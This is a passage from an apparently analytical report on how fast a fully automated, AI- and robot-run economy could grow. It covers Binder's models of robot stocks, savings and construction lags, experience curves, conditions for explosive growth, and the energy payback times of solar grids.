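In Binder's model, the number of robots grows from almost none to 20 million in about four years at emergency utilization, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth year. Binder finds this broadly consistent with Denain and Rivière's estimates, but the match is less close than it appears because his robots all work in the United States, while theirs would have to supply the whole world. If the American economy alone needed 20 million robots within four years, other countries would have to wait or manufacturers would have to build more than the 5 to 10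 million a year that Denain and Rivière think plausible. However, each robot in Binder's model does the work of about four people, and many could be arms or wheeled machines that need fewer scarce parts than a humanoid.

### Construction delays and old capital

Construction lags slow expansion more during the changeover than in steady growth. If every new plant takes an extra half year to start operating, the first doubling of utilities takes 4.1 years instead of 2.4. The delay is more than three times the lag because construction happens in stages, and each stage has to wait for the one before. Builders first need more machine tools, then the steelworks and turbine plants that those tools equip, and then the power stations.

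Binder estimates that a realistic average construction lag is 0.3 to 0.5 years, using six months for structures and just over a month for equipment. These lags would suit a mature robot economy better than one whose machines are just learning to build. He also assumes that no projects are under way at the start, so nothing new opens until the first lag has passed. This is slightly pessimistic, because many factories and power stations are always under construction.

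The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, machines and other fixed assets. Much of this is in houses, offices, shops and hospitals that a fast-growing economy would have in excess. Binder lets the planner demolish any of it and reuse a fraction of the components. Even when that fraction is unrealistically high, the first doubling of utilities comes only a few months sooner, because people still need most of the buildings and houses contain little that is useful in a steelworks.

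Converting car plants, as in wartime, can multiply the output of a few products, but it adds little to the supply of electricity or steel. Binder also let households in his model postpone purchases of durable goods such as cars and appliances, which made almost no difference. He puts durables at under 2% of consumption, which seems low. In official statistics they make up about a tenth of American consumer spending, although much of that goes to imports and retailers' margins. A government that stopped car production could probably gain more than his model suggests.

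### Saving and consumption

The fastest path requires people to go years without any improvement in their living standards while the economy multiplies. The savings rate, the share of output that goes to investment, passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Binder doesn't expect any real society to do this.

Economists usually handle this choice with a Ramsey model, in which a planner weighs consumption today against more consumption later, using a discount rate that measures how much less people value the future. Binder decided against one because he saw no good way to choose the discount rate for such an unusual period. An arms race would push savings up, while attractive new products, or fear that there might be no future to save for, would push them down.

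He tried two simpler rules. The first holds consumption flat for a year and then raises it at a steady rate. The flat year is necessary because several industries now sell their entire surplus to consumers and have nothing left to expand with. Even with consumption rising, utilities can double in about 3.2 years, and the savings rate stays near 50% for the first two years. The second rule invests a fixed share of GDP, or less if that would push consumption below today's level. The table shows results in years for this second rule combined with construction lags, at emergency utilization and central labour costs.

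| Savings rate | First doubling, no lag | First doubling, half-year lag | First doubling, one-year lag | Second doubling complete, half-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 70% or more | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 8.5 |

With 50% savings and a half-year lag, utilities double in 4.3 years and double again 2.3 years later. Saving more than about 70% brings no further gain, because the machinery and metal industries can't expand faster. With 20% savings and no lag, the first doubling still takes less than six years. In the comments on Forethought's note, a co-author made a similar estimate. He pointed out that the note assumes full reinvestment, and that robots would take about five times as long to double if people kept consuming 80% of output.

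A savings rate of 50% is higher than any large country has sustained, though China came fairly close at about 40%. Automation would probably raise savings by itself, because workers spend most of what they earn, while the owners of capital tend to save more, and full automation would shift nearly all income to the owners. The benefits of saving would also arrive unusually quickly. In Binder's model, an economy that saves 60 to 80% of its output overtakes low-saving economies in consumption within a few years, and by the eighth year its people consume far more.

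### Who would buy so much?

One objection is that factories don't produce goods nobody will buy. Households can use only so many cars and refrigerators, and people who have lost their jobs to robots can afford fewer of them.

In the first years, though, the main customers would be firms rather than households, because half or more of output would be machinery, steel and buildings that firms buy to expand. This answers the objection about demand only for a while, since machinery is worth buying only if someone eventually wants the goods it helps produce. Binder replies that people want far more than they have. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, before counting new luxuries such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. A tenfold increase is a little over three doublings, which would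 take most of a decade even on the faster paths.

People who want more goods also need the income to pay for them. Every dollar of output is income for somebody, so total demand need not fall short, but the income might go to a few owners who already have everything they want. Factories would then stand idle unless those owners invested the income, gave it away or paid it in taxes. Binder's argument about living standards therefore shows that there would be enough uses for the output, but it depends on governments or owners directing money to unmet needs.

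Binder's argument from rivalry doesn't depend on consumer demand. If two rival states each double their industry every year, the one that starts two years earlier will have four times as much production, which it can use to make weapons. Companies face a milder version of this pressure, because one that pays out its profits will soon be much smaller than one that reinvests them. Binder therefore expects whoever controls the machines to reinvest most of their output. This reasoning is convincing for hostile great powers but weaker for companies, which usually stop expanding when prices fall below costs, whatever their competitors do.

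### What a perfect planner leaves out

Binder's planner knows on the first day that full automation has arrived and never builds the wrong factory. Real investors would have to find out which robots work, and could go bankrupt if they guessed wrong. Wachter and Wachter warn that the big technology firms already face that risk unless their profits grow in line with their spending. If investors hesitated for two years, every date in Binder's tables would be about two years later. A crash might delay the changeover further, though the factories and data centres would remain.

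The planner also coordinates producers, so steelmakers expand just in time for the machine shops, which expand just in time for the turbine makers. In a market, each might wait for firm orders, as turbine makers do now. As with chips, a shortage of reducers wouldn't show up in the model, because it groups them with other machinery.

Binder also assumes that American net exports stay fixed and that domestic plants make everything the expansion needs. But Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids that TechNode counted in the first half of 2026, and Denain and Rivière found that most robot parts suppliers have clustered near them. The United States would have to import far more robots than the model allows or build a supply chain it now lacks. China could start much closer to the right mix of industries, so its first doubling might well come sooner.

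Some omissions make the estimates too slow. By the time AI could automate everything, companies would probably have spent years building robots, chip plants and power stations, so the economy would start with a better mix of capital than it had in 2017. Binder also leaves out human labour directed by AI, although people could do much of the early building, and holds technology fixed.

Binder thinks the first doubling of energy production would most plausibly take four to five years, and he finds it hard to see it taking much more than seven. His range is reasonable for a country that treats the build-out as a national priority and finances suppliers throughout the supply chain. With ordinary investors and savings closer to today's, six or seven years seems a better guess. Both estimates count from full automation. Robots that could do only some of the work would start the expansion earlier,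 but it would be slower.

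## How AI research could speed up growth further

Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would take four to five years to double its energy production and would later double about once a year. Both figures assume that technology doesn't improve. But such an economy would do a lot of research and make far more machines than have ever been made, and both should make machines cheaper. The economy could then build more machines with the same output, so it would double sooner, and as it grew it could do still more research.

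### Experience curves

A product's unit cost tends to fall by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. This regularity is called an experience curve:

C(Q) = C₀ × (Q ÷ Q₀)^(−1/m)

C₀ is the unit cost when cumulative production is Q₀, C(Q) is the unit cost when it is Q, and m is the number of doublings of cumulative production that halve the unit cost. If m is 3, each doubling cuts the cost by 21%.

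Davidson and Hadshar collected values of m from published studies. The last column follows from the formula.

| Sector | Doublings that halve the cost (m) | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |
| Hardware industries | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
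| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |

The robot figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not provide its raw data. Even for solar panels, m is uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says the price falls about 20% with each doubling of installed capacity, which makes m about 3.1. But it also reports that the price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. Those numbers imply a fall of about 27% per doubling, which makes m about 2.2.

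The table also mixes two kinds of evidence. For chips, agriculture and the whole economy, economists measured how much research it takes to raise productivity, rather than how much production it takes. Those figures apply to production only if research grows at the same rate. If AI made research grow faster than production, costs would fall more with each doubling of production.

### A shrinking doubling time

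Suppose an economy initially doubles in one year, and its doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. The tenth takes six and a half weeks. Ten doublings therefore take about 5.4 years, instead of the ten years they would take if the doubling time stayed constant.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of m, assuming that the doubling time halves whenever costs do.

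| m | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth | Time by which output would be infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years | 6½ weeks | 6 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 6 months | 10 years |
| 10 | 10 years | 1 year | 20 years |

Output reaches infinity in a finite time because each group of doublings takes half as long as the one before. With m at 3, the groups take 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … years, which adds up to six years. The hyperbolic curve described earlier reaches infinity about a year sooner because its growth rate rises smoothly instead of in steps.

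Construction lags would prevent this, because they make growth rise much more slowly than k, the amount of new capital that each unit of capital makes per year. With a lag of three months, growth is 0.82 per year if k is 1, 3.8 if k is 10, 9.4 if k is 100, and only 16 if k is 1,000, which is a doubling time of about two weeks. Machines a thousand times as productive would therefore make the economy grow only about 20 times as fast, unless builders also shortened the lag.

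Costs can't halve forever either. Chemistry sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026) reports that the world's best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. Decades of effort have barely changed that ratio. The energy needed per tonne can halve only about once more, though engineers could still save energy by using less metal.

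### Which costs have to fall

Cheaper robots alone would do little for growth, since making robots and their computing free would raise Binder's growth rate with technology frozen by less than a tenth. The economy's doubling time can halve only if factories, machine tools and steel become cheaper too.

Humanoid robots could get cheaper quickly because so few exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that companies have made about 100,000 and calculate that a 100,000-fold increase would take 16.6 doublings. If the cost fell by 20% with each doubling, as it has for solar, it would fall by about 97.5% in total. Older industries have already produced much more. If an industry has made 30 times its present yearly output and its output starts doubling every year, its cumulative production will take about four and a half years to double and another year and a half to double again. Costs in construction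 and metals would therefore fall slowly in the first few years, even if the experience curve held exactly.

Past cost reductions also came partly from saving labour, which adds little to growth once robots are cheap. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, the maximum growth rate of an automated economy more than halved between 1947 and 2017, because labour was expensive and firms replaced it with equipment. American output grew roughly ninefold over that period, a little over three doublings, so the maximum growth rate should have about doubled if the whole-economy value of m applied to capital. Research in an automated economy would focus on saving capital instead, but how fast it would succeed is unknown, because no economy has had such a strong reason to try.

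### How much faster could research go?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would probably bring a century of technological progress within a decade of matching human researchers. Their model is

growth rate of technology = a × S^λ × A^(−β)

where S is total research effort, A is the level of technology and a is a constant. They set λ to 0.75, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and β to 2.4, because ideas get harder to find. With research effort growing 4% a year, as it roughly has for the past century, technology improves by 1.25% a year.

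For technology to improve ten times as fast for a decade, research effort would have to jump about 21-fold at the start and then grow 40% a year, a total increase of about 600-fold. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year, or about 10-million-fold in a decade, which produces more than 300 years of progress in the model.

At 1.25% a year, a century of progress multiplies productivity by about 3.5. If all of it went into making capital cheaper, a doubling time of one year would fall to about 15 weeks over the decade. The example with m at 3 requires faster progress, because its doubling time falls eightfold in just over five years. That would take about 170 years at the normal pace of research. The experience curve in effect assumes that engineers learn as much from a doubling of production that takes six weeks as from one that takes 20 years.

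Physical experiments cast doubt on whether AI research could speed up growth further. Some have to be run one after another, and others can't be sped up by adding researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse tried a version of their model in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. In that version, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort speeds up progress only about 13-fold, even if ideas don't get harder to find. They concede that if ideas do get harder to find, it is no longer clear that a century of progress would happen in a decade.

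They give several reasons to expect rapid progress anyway. Researchers could reuse old data, run simulations and spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments. Robots could carry out many experiments in parallel. They also point out that overall progress could be fast even if some fields made no progress, because mathematics and computer science need few experiments. That argument is weak for industrial growth, which depends on metallurgy, chemistry and construction. The argument about better experiments is stronger, because a growing industrial base could also build many more laboratories and pilot plants.

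### When automated research makes growth explosive

Economists call growth explosive when the growth rate itself keeps rising. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) derives a condition for this in a model where research in each sector helps research in the others, and output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

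A simplified model with the same ingredients shows how the condition works. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, and the amount of AI labour rises by 1%. Research effort then rises by f%. Let s, h and p be the percentage improvements in software, computer chips and general technology that come from 1% more research. Software improves by f × s%, and the computation that a dollar buys rises by f × h%. Once ordinary capital has caught up, better general technology raises output by f × p/ℓ%, where ℓ is labour's share of income. The extra AI workers raise output by another f%. Higher output pays for more chips, so all four effects add to AI labour. The loop sustains itself if

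f × (s + h + p/ℓ + 1) > 1

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives values of about 1.2 for s and 5 for h. With p at one third and ℓ at 0.6, the bracket comes to 7.8, so growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of tasks. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports the same threshold for its full model.

Most of the 7.8 comes from chips. If chips stopped improving, the threshold would rise to about 36%. In the full model, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much for explosive growth as automating one in producing final goods, compared with five times in the simplified version. So a low threshold depends on chips continuing to improve as they have. But Forethought estimates that they could become only about 100 times better within the current paradigm, and about a million times better before reaching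 a basic physical limit.

At full automation, f is 1, and the last term alone brings the left side to 1. Any improvement in technology then makes growth accelerate until resources run short. Forethought puts the chance of accelerating AI progress at about 90% if AI and robots do all the work of improving software, designing chips and building chip factories, leaving aside regulation and conflict. It gives about 50% for software alone.

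Davidson and colleagues note that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach very fast growth. But in a simulation with software research fully automated and 5% of tasks automated elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years. The 13% figure also depends on the assumption that tasks only humans can do never hold back the rest. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter, but find that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

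Research labour could become abundant before industry expands if improvements in AI software sustain themselves without more chips or human researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that this requires two conditions:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

The exponent λ again stands for duplicated work, and β for ideas getting harder to find. As AI technology advances, η measures how quickly efficiency (the research done per chip) rises, and μ measures how quickly capability grows, shrinking the share of tasks that only humans can do. The parameter σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans hold back progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

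Each condition holds if the left side of its inequality divided by the right exceeds 1. Tadepalli estimates this ratio at 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. He leaves out the need for chips to run experiments, which could also slow progress. If software can't sustain its own acceleration, research effort will depend more on how quickly companies can build chip factories, so it will be less able to grow faster than production.

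### Testing takes time

Energy technologies from air conditioning to solar panels have taken an average of over 30 years to go from invention to first sale, according to the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*. Much of that delay came from waiting for funding, customers and complementary technologies rather than from testing. An economy that prioritized speed could avoid much of that wait. But the IEA also writes that finding a new material by computer is less than half of the innovation task. Engineers still have to build prototypes, work out how to manufacture the material and test it with the other parts of a device.

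Durability is hard to test quickly. One of the catalysts in Binder's design for a fast-growing solar economy has to last a year, but researchers have demonstrated it for only hundreds of hours. An economy that doubles annually would double in the time it takes to run a full-year test. Fast growth partly eases this problem, because equipment that only has to last a year needs much shorter tests than equipment built to last 25 years.

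AI can also shorten the tests. In 2020 researchers at Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute trained a model to predict a battery's lifetime from its first charging cycles. Using the model and tests on real cells, they searched 224 fast-charging methods for ones that give batteries a long life. The search took 16 days, while full tests would have taken more than 500. Such predictions work best for kinds of wear that the model has seen before, and a new material may fail in a different way.

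### What AI has built and tested so far

AI has predicted far more battery materials than have become products. SolarQuarter's *AI's Power Surge* (2024) describes how Microsoft and an American government laboratory used AI to narrow 32.5 million possible solid electrolytes for lithium batteries to 23. The laboratory then made and tested a family of materials in which sodium replaces some of the lithium. In a Swedish search, researchers narrowed 45 million possible cathode molecules to about 4,600 promising ones, but these were only computer predictions.

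AI-guided research on solar materials has produced working cells. In 2024 researchers in Karlsruhe and Erlangen made and tested about 100 molecules for carrying charge in perovskite solar cells, then trained a model on the results. They used the model to choose more candidates from about a million possibilities, and the best cell they built with these reached 26.2% efficiency, about two percentage points above their reference cell. This was a small laboratory cell, and its efficiency doesn't show how cheaply a factory could make large panels.

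AI has also controlled fusion plasmas in working machines. Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported in 2022 that an AI system had shaped the plasma in a Swiss reactor by adjusting 19 magnetic coils. A Princeton-led team showed in 2024 that AI could predict a common instability about 300 milliseconds ahead and steer the plasma away from it. Neither machine was a power station. Down To Earth's *IEA State of Energy Innovation 2026* reports that laboratories in five countries set new fusion records in 2025, but that materials and fuel cycles remain major problems. Solving these problems will take physical tests as well as better control.

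For fission reactors, AI has mainly helped with simulation and paperwork. In 2025, Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a system that drafts the engineering and safety reports for licence applications. The system could save months of work, but it doesn't test fuel or steel.

AI-assisted chip design has gone furthest towards mass production. Google has used AI to lay out parts of several generations of its AI chips, which outside manufacturers produce and Google runs in its data centres. Other researchers dispute how much better these layouts are than those from conventional software. In 2025 Google reported that its AlphaEvolve system had simplified an arithmetic circuit and that engineers had included the change in an upcoming chip.

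Automated laboratories could narrow the gap between prediction and testing. Robots at Berkeley Lab's A-Lab mix, heat and analyse powders without human help. Its developers reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, but other chemists argued that it had misidentified many of them and that none was clearly new. Berkeley Lab (2026) is leading work on FORUM-AI, a planned system that would let scientists test many hypotheses at once by combining supercomputer simulations with robotic experiments.

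These results are a lower limit on what AI can contribute, because the AI systems behind them were much weaker than those of late 2026. They show that AI can speed up the search for good designs and sometimes the testing. None measures how much AI lowers the cost of building factories or machines, which matters most for the doubling time.

### How fast could machines ever copy themselves?

Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate a top speed. The table adds some plants and microbes, with figures from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Binder, and Asimov Press's *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*.

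| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions | What it lives on |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium | about 10 minutes | ready-made nutrients |
| *E. coli* | 20 minutes | ready-made nutrients |
| Fastest algae and cyanobacteria | about 2 hours | light, carbon dioxide and minerals |
| Duckweed | less than 2 days | light, carbon dioxide and minerals |
| Fruit flies | 1 to 7 days | other organisms |
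| Rats | about 6 weeks | other organisms |

Fruit flies show that a machine with a brain, senses and moving parts can copy itself within days. A calculation by the physicist Jeremy England, reported in *How quickly can a bacterium grow?* (Trafton, 2013), implies that bacteria could grow dramatically faster than they do without breaking the second law of thermodynamics. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that evolution can't plan ahead as engineers can, so it can't accept a short-term disadvantage to build infrastructure that would make later generations grow faster.

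But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made. They resemble a small industry that buys its parts from a larger economy, so their doubling times are weak evidence of how fast a whole economy could grow. Algae and duckweed are better comparisons because they build themselves from raw materials and sunlight. Binder objects that algae can't generate electricity, maintain a large, stable structure or move energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power an industrial economy. Biology therefore shows that the laws of physics allow very fast copying, but not that machines able to make steel, chips and vehicles could copy themselves as quickly.

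Davidson and Hadshar also ask whether technology could improve enough before the Earth fills up with robots. They start from fewer than 100,000 humanoids and calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power a billion times as many. That allows about 30 doublings, enough on their experience curves to cut the doubling time from a year to between a few hours and a few days.

Counting doublings from today's number of humanoids makes the result too optimistic, because today's robots are a tiny part of the economy. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth is about 420 times present energy use, which leaves room for fewer than nine doublings of energy use. If the doubling time starts at a year and halves with every three doublings, it falls to about seven weeks. It falls to about a day if it halves with every doubling, and to three or four months if it halves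 with every five. Doubling times of hours would therefore require technology to improve much faster than it has in most industries, or research to run far ahead of production.

Making machines smaller is another way to speed up copying. An engineer commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* argues that most industrial processes run five times faster if everything is five times smaller, and estimates that an economy of such machines would double in about five weeks. The miniature factories could later build full-sized ones. But ovens, heat flow and electric motors don't follow this rule, and nobody has tested whether a complete set of small factories could make all its own parts.

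In molecular manufacturing, the last of Davidson and Hadshar's three stages, microscopic machines would assemble products almost atom by atom, which would speed up growth much further. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling. No one has built a general-purpose system of this kind, so estimates of its speed depend on physical limits and analogies with cells.

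*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* explains why even this technology would not make energy supply double in hours. The strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a battery can hold and determines how much energy it takes to make the battery's materials. Power lines need a certain amount of metal, however small the machines that make them. An economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still need weeks to double its energy supply. Binder can't rule out a doubling in several days if the economy did all its work next to the solar panels. These limits apply only to energy, and he thinks vehicles, robots and chips might take longer to multiply because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing.

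## How fast an energy system can pay for its own growth

Making steel, silicon and copper wire takes energy, so an energy system can grow only as fast as it can supply the energy for its own expansion. The energy payback time is the time a system takes to produce the energy that went into building it. It sets an upper limit on growth:

g ≤ 1 ÷ T

Here g is the growth rate per year and T is the payback time in years.

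Suppose a solar plant produces 100 kilowatts (kW) on average, or 876 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, and building it took 876 MWh, so its energy payback time is one year. If all its electricity goes into building more plants like it, and each new panel starts working at once, capacity grows at a rate of 1 per year and doubles every 8.3 months. The doubling time is shorter than the payback time because new panels help power the production of more panels. If half the electricity goes to other uses, growth can't exceed 0.5 per year. Both limits would hold even if steel, land and robots were free.

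### What published payback times measure

Life-cycle studies add up the energy that goes into a product from mining to disposal. Much of the solar data comes from IEA PVPS, the International Energy Agency's research programme on solar electricity. IEA PVPS (2026) updated its figures for silicon panels with assessments of 83 factories, collected through French solar tenders between 2022 and 2025. The programme's reference rooftop system yields 976 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year per kilowatt of panels, according to pv magazine India's *IEA PVPS releases fact sheet on environmental life cycle assessment* (2024). That is an average output of 11% of the panels' rating. A desert site with a third more sunlight would shorten the energy payback time by about a quarter.

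IEA PVPS calculates energy payback time in non-renewable primary energy rather than delivered electricity, and this choice can change the result severalfold. Suppose making and installing some panels takes 900 kWh of fuel, and the panels deliver 600 kWh of electricity a year. Measured in delivered electricity, their payback time is a year and a half. But a power station might burn 1,800 kWh of fuel to generate 600 kWh of electricity, so in primary energy their payback time is six months. The primary-energy figure is the time panels take to save as much fuel as was used to make and install them. Delivered electricity is the safer measure for an economy that has to run on its own solar power, though it overstates the payback time if factories can replace their fuel with a smaller amount of electricity.

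Binder estimates that today's silicon panels in large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. His input-output tables give a figure of 1.6 years, measured in delivered electricity, for an economy that runs entirely on solar. At 1.6 years, growth can't exceed 0.64 per year, a doubling time of 13 months.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied AI-driven growth, argued in 2020 that energy payback times were already short enough for solar to power its own expansion. The constraint was financial. Panels took several times longer to earn back their cost than to generate the energy used to make them, because most of the cost was labour and equipment. Cheaper energy would therefore not help much. If energy is a fifth of the cost of a panel, halving the price of energy makes the panel only 10% cheaper. Cheaper panels then lower energy prices further,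 which reduces the panel's cost by about another 1%.

Shulman argued that AI and robots could remove the need for human labour, which would make energy payback time matter much more. Extrapolating past improvements, he suggested that payback time could fall to a few months once solar supplied a large share of today's energy use, and to weeks or even days at a far larger scale. A trend extrapolated over that many doublings is weak evidence, but Binder reached a similar range without relying on the trend, by adding up the materials in a specific design.

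### Fossil fuels, nuclear power and solar at expected costs

*The AI Industrial Explosion* compares energy sources by modeling an American power supply that relies entirely on one technology at a time. Binder took cost projections from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, split each technology's cost among the industries that would supply it, and recalculated the economy's maximum growth rate. The results assume full automation, emergency utilization and his central estimates of robot and computing costs, and they leave out construction lags.

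| Energy source | Growth rate per year, 2030 costs | Growth rate per year, 2035 costs | Doubling time, 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's mostly fossil supply | 0.79 | – | 11 months |
| The same, with oil and gas five times as costly to extract | 0.58 | – | 14 months |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 0.74 | 12 months |
| Wind without storage | 0.65 | 0.67 | 13 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 0.51 | 17 months |
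| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.45 | 0.49 | 18 months |

An energy system built on fossil fuels can grow fastest because gas and coal plants need little capital for the power they provide. Fossil fuels could support the first doubling of the world's capital, but oil could not support much more. Binder estimates that this doubling would use 700 billion to 1 trillion of the 1.5 trillion barrels of oil that remain recoverable. Gas would last for about three doublings and coal for longer, but burning that much would severely damage the climate.

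The solar row with batteries is more realistic than the one without storage, which gives too high a rate. Emergency utilization requires factories to run day and night, and they can't do that if their power stops at sunset. If they ran only in daylight, the economy would need much more machinery for the same output.

But four hours of storage may be too little. Ember's *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025) calculates that supplying a steady 1 kW through an average day in Las Vegas takes 5 kW of panels and a 17 kWh battery. A four-hour battery as powerful as the panels would store 20 kWh, which is enough, but one matched to the steady load would store only 4 kWh. Solar farms usually have batteries less powerful than their panels, so four hours is probably not enough. If the grid needed twice as many batteries as Binder assumes, growth would be about 0.34 per year, a doubling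 time of about two years, based on a rough extrapolation from his solar rows.

Falling prices could offset some of that, since the cost projections date from 2024, before batteries became 45% cheaper in one year. An economy trying to grow fast would also have little reason to pay for perfect reliability. *Harnessing the Sun*, an atlas from Ember's futures team, models a constant load in 5,000 regions worldwide. It finds that raising the share of hours with power from 95% to 99% adds about 20% to the cost of electricity, and that the final 1% costs several times as much again. A factory that loses power for 3% of the year loses only about 3% of its output, so its owners would usually do better to accept the outages and spend the money on more factories.

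Binder also assumes that one unit of electricity can replace every three units of fuel energy, which favours all the electric options. That ratio is reasonable for engines, because electric motors waste much less energy, but too generous for furnaces, since burning fuel already turns most of its energy into heat. A fast-growing economy would make a lot of metal, so it would probably need more electricity than he allows for.

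In a separate calculation, Binder excludes everything that firms buy for human staff and calculates how long each industry takes to produce the amount of its own product needed to expand. Machine tools take about a month and steel about 18 days. Solar electricity takes 1.6 years, far longer than any other industry he lists. Switching this economy from fossil fuels to solar cuts its maximum growth rate from 1.15 to 0.48 per year. These rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table because the setups differ, but under both setups energy would be a major constraint on an automated economy that ran on today's solar technology.

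### Solar panels built to last one year

Manufacturers design today's solar panels to survive outdoors for 25 years or more, and most of their mass is there for durability. An economy that doubles every few months gains little from such long lifetimes. Binder therefore asked how little energy it would take to build a complete solar grid if every part had to last only one year. He allowed for decades of engineering progress, but only with known physical methods.

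The energy needed to build the system depends on the mass of each part and the energy needed to make each kilogram of its material. Most materials in the design differ by about tenfold or less in energy per kilogram, but layer thickness can vary far more, so most of the energy saving comes from making parts thin.

**The panel** is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, including the steel staples that hold it to the ground. Machines would unroll it across a field, much as farmers lay plastic sheeting over crops. The film contains two layers of perovskite, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Perovskites are a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. The top layer captures visible light and the bottom one captures infrared. Plastic accounts for about half the energy needed to make the film, and the perovskite for about 7%.

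Binder assumes the film converts 25% of sunlight to electricity, and that dirt, heat and wiring reduce its output by a fifth. At a sunny site that receives 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, each square metre of film delivers 40 watts. Making a square metre takes 4.1 megajoules (MJ, a million joules), so generating the energy used to make the film alone takes about 28 hours.

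The wiring takes more energy to make than the panels once the power has to travel far. Copper cables carry the current to a converter in the middle of each hectare. The converter raises the voltage, and aluminium lines on steel towers carry the power to the factories. Higher voltage reduces losses, so the conductor can be thinner, but it requires taller towers. Binder finds that the best compromise is about ±500,000 volts relative to ground.

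**The storage** consists of iron-air batteries that hold about 12 hours of the system's average output. They store energy by turning iron oxide into iron and release it by letting the iron rust again. Iron ore takes almost no energy to obtain, but the batteries return only about 55% of the electricity that goes into them. The first charge accounts for more than a third of the energy needed to build them. It takes three electrons to turn each iron atom in the ore into metal, but later charges take only two, so the energy spent on the third is never recovered.

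The table shows the result for a grid with storage and 1,000 km of transmission. The last column gives the payback time if making each material took only the minimum energy that chemistry requires.

| Part | Energy per watt of average output | Payback time at today's energy cost of materials | Payback time at the chemical minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 0.15 MJ | 1.8 days | 0.5 days |
| Wiring, conversion and transmission | 0.57 MJ | 6.6 days | 2.3 days |
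| Storage | 0.17 MJ | 2.0 days | 0.6 days |
| Total | 0.90 MJ | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |

The minimum exists because separating a metal from its ore means breaking chemical bonds. For aluminium, the minimum is 29 MJ per kilogram, compared with 76 MJ in Binder's figures for current methods. Copper ore contains sulphur, which releases so much energy when it oxidises that the theoretical minimum is below zero. Producing copper still takes 37 MJ per kilogram, partly because miners dig and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. No industry could reach the chemical minimum for every material, so 3.4 days is a lower limit.

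The distance between the panels and the factories affects payback time more than any other design choice. With storage, the payback time is 4.3 days if the factories are beside the panels and 28 days if the power travels 3,000 km. Storage increases the energy needed to build the system over short distances but reduces it over long ones, because a line without storage must carry the noon peak and is idle all night, so it needs about two and a half times as much conductor for the same average power.

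### Delays and the energy in new factories

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow growth of 35 per year, or a doubling every week, if the energy spent on a panel produced a working panel immediately. In Binder's design, energy goes into materials an average of 2.4 days before the grid delivers power, which cuts the maximum growth rate to 29 per year. Refining copper and nickel takes about a week, but those metals account for only around 4% of the energy. Much of the delay is the wait for sunrise, because a solar field finished at dusk can't produce power until morning.

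The factories that make the grid matter more. A smelter takes energy to build, and each tonne of aluminium has to carry a share of it. When growth is slow, a smelter spreads this energy over years of production. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, half of all smelters are less than two weeks old and have made very little, so each tonne carries a much larger share. The total energy per unit of product is

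E = D × (1 + gb)

D is the energy used directly to make the product. The breakeven time, b, is how long the factory takes to use as much energy in production as went into building it. The average age of capital in a growing economy is 1/g, so gb is the ratio of the breakeven time to that average age.

Binder's aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 million MJ to build and uses 62 million MJ a year to make about 810 tonnes. Its breakeven time is 16 days. The energy used to build the cell adds only 4% to the energy needed per tonne if it is spread over a full year of production, but almost 90% at a growth rate of 20 per year. The plant that makes silicon switches for the converters has a breakeven time of 151 days, so at that growth rate, building such plants takes about eight times as much energy as running them.

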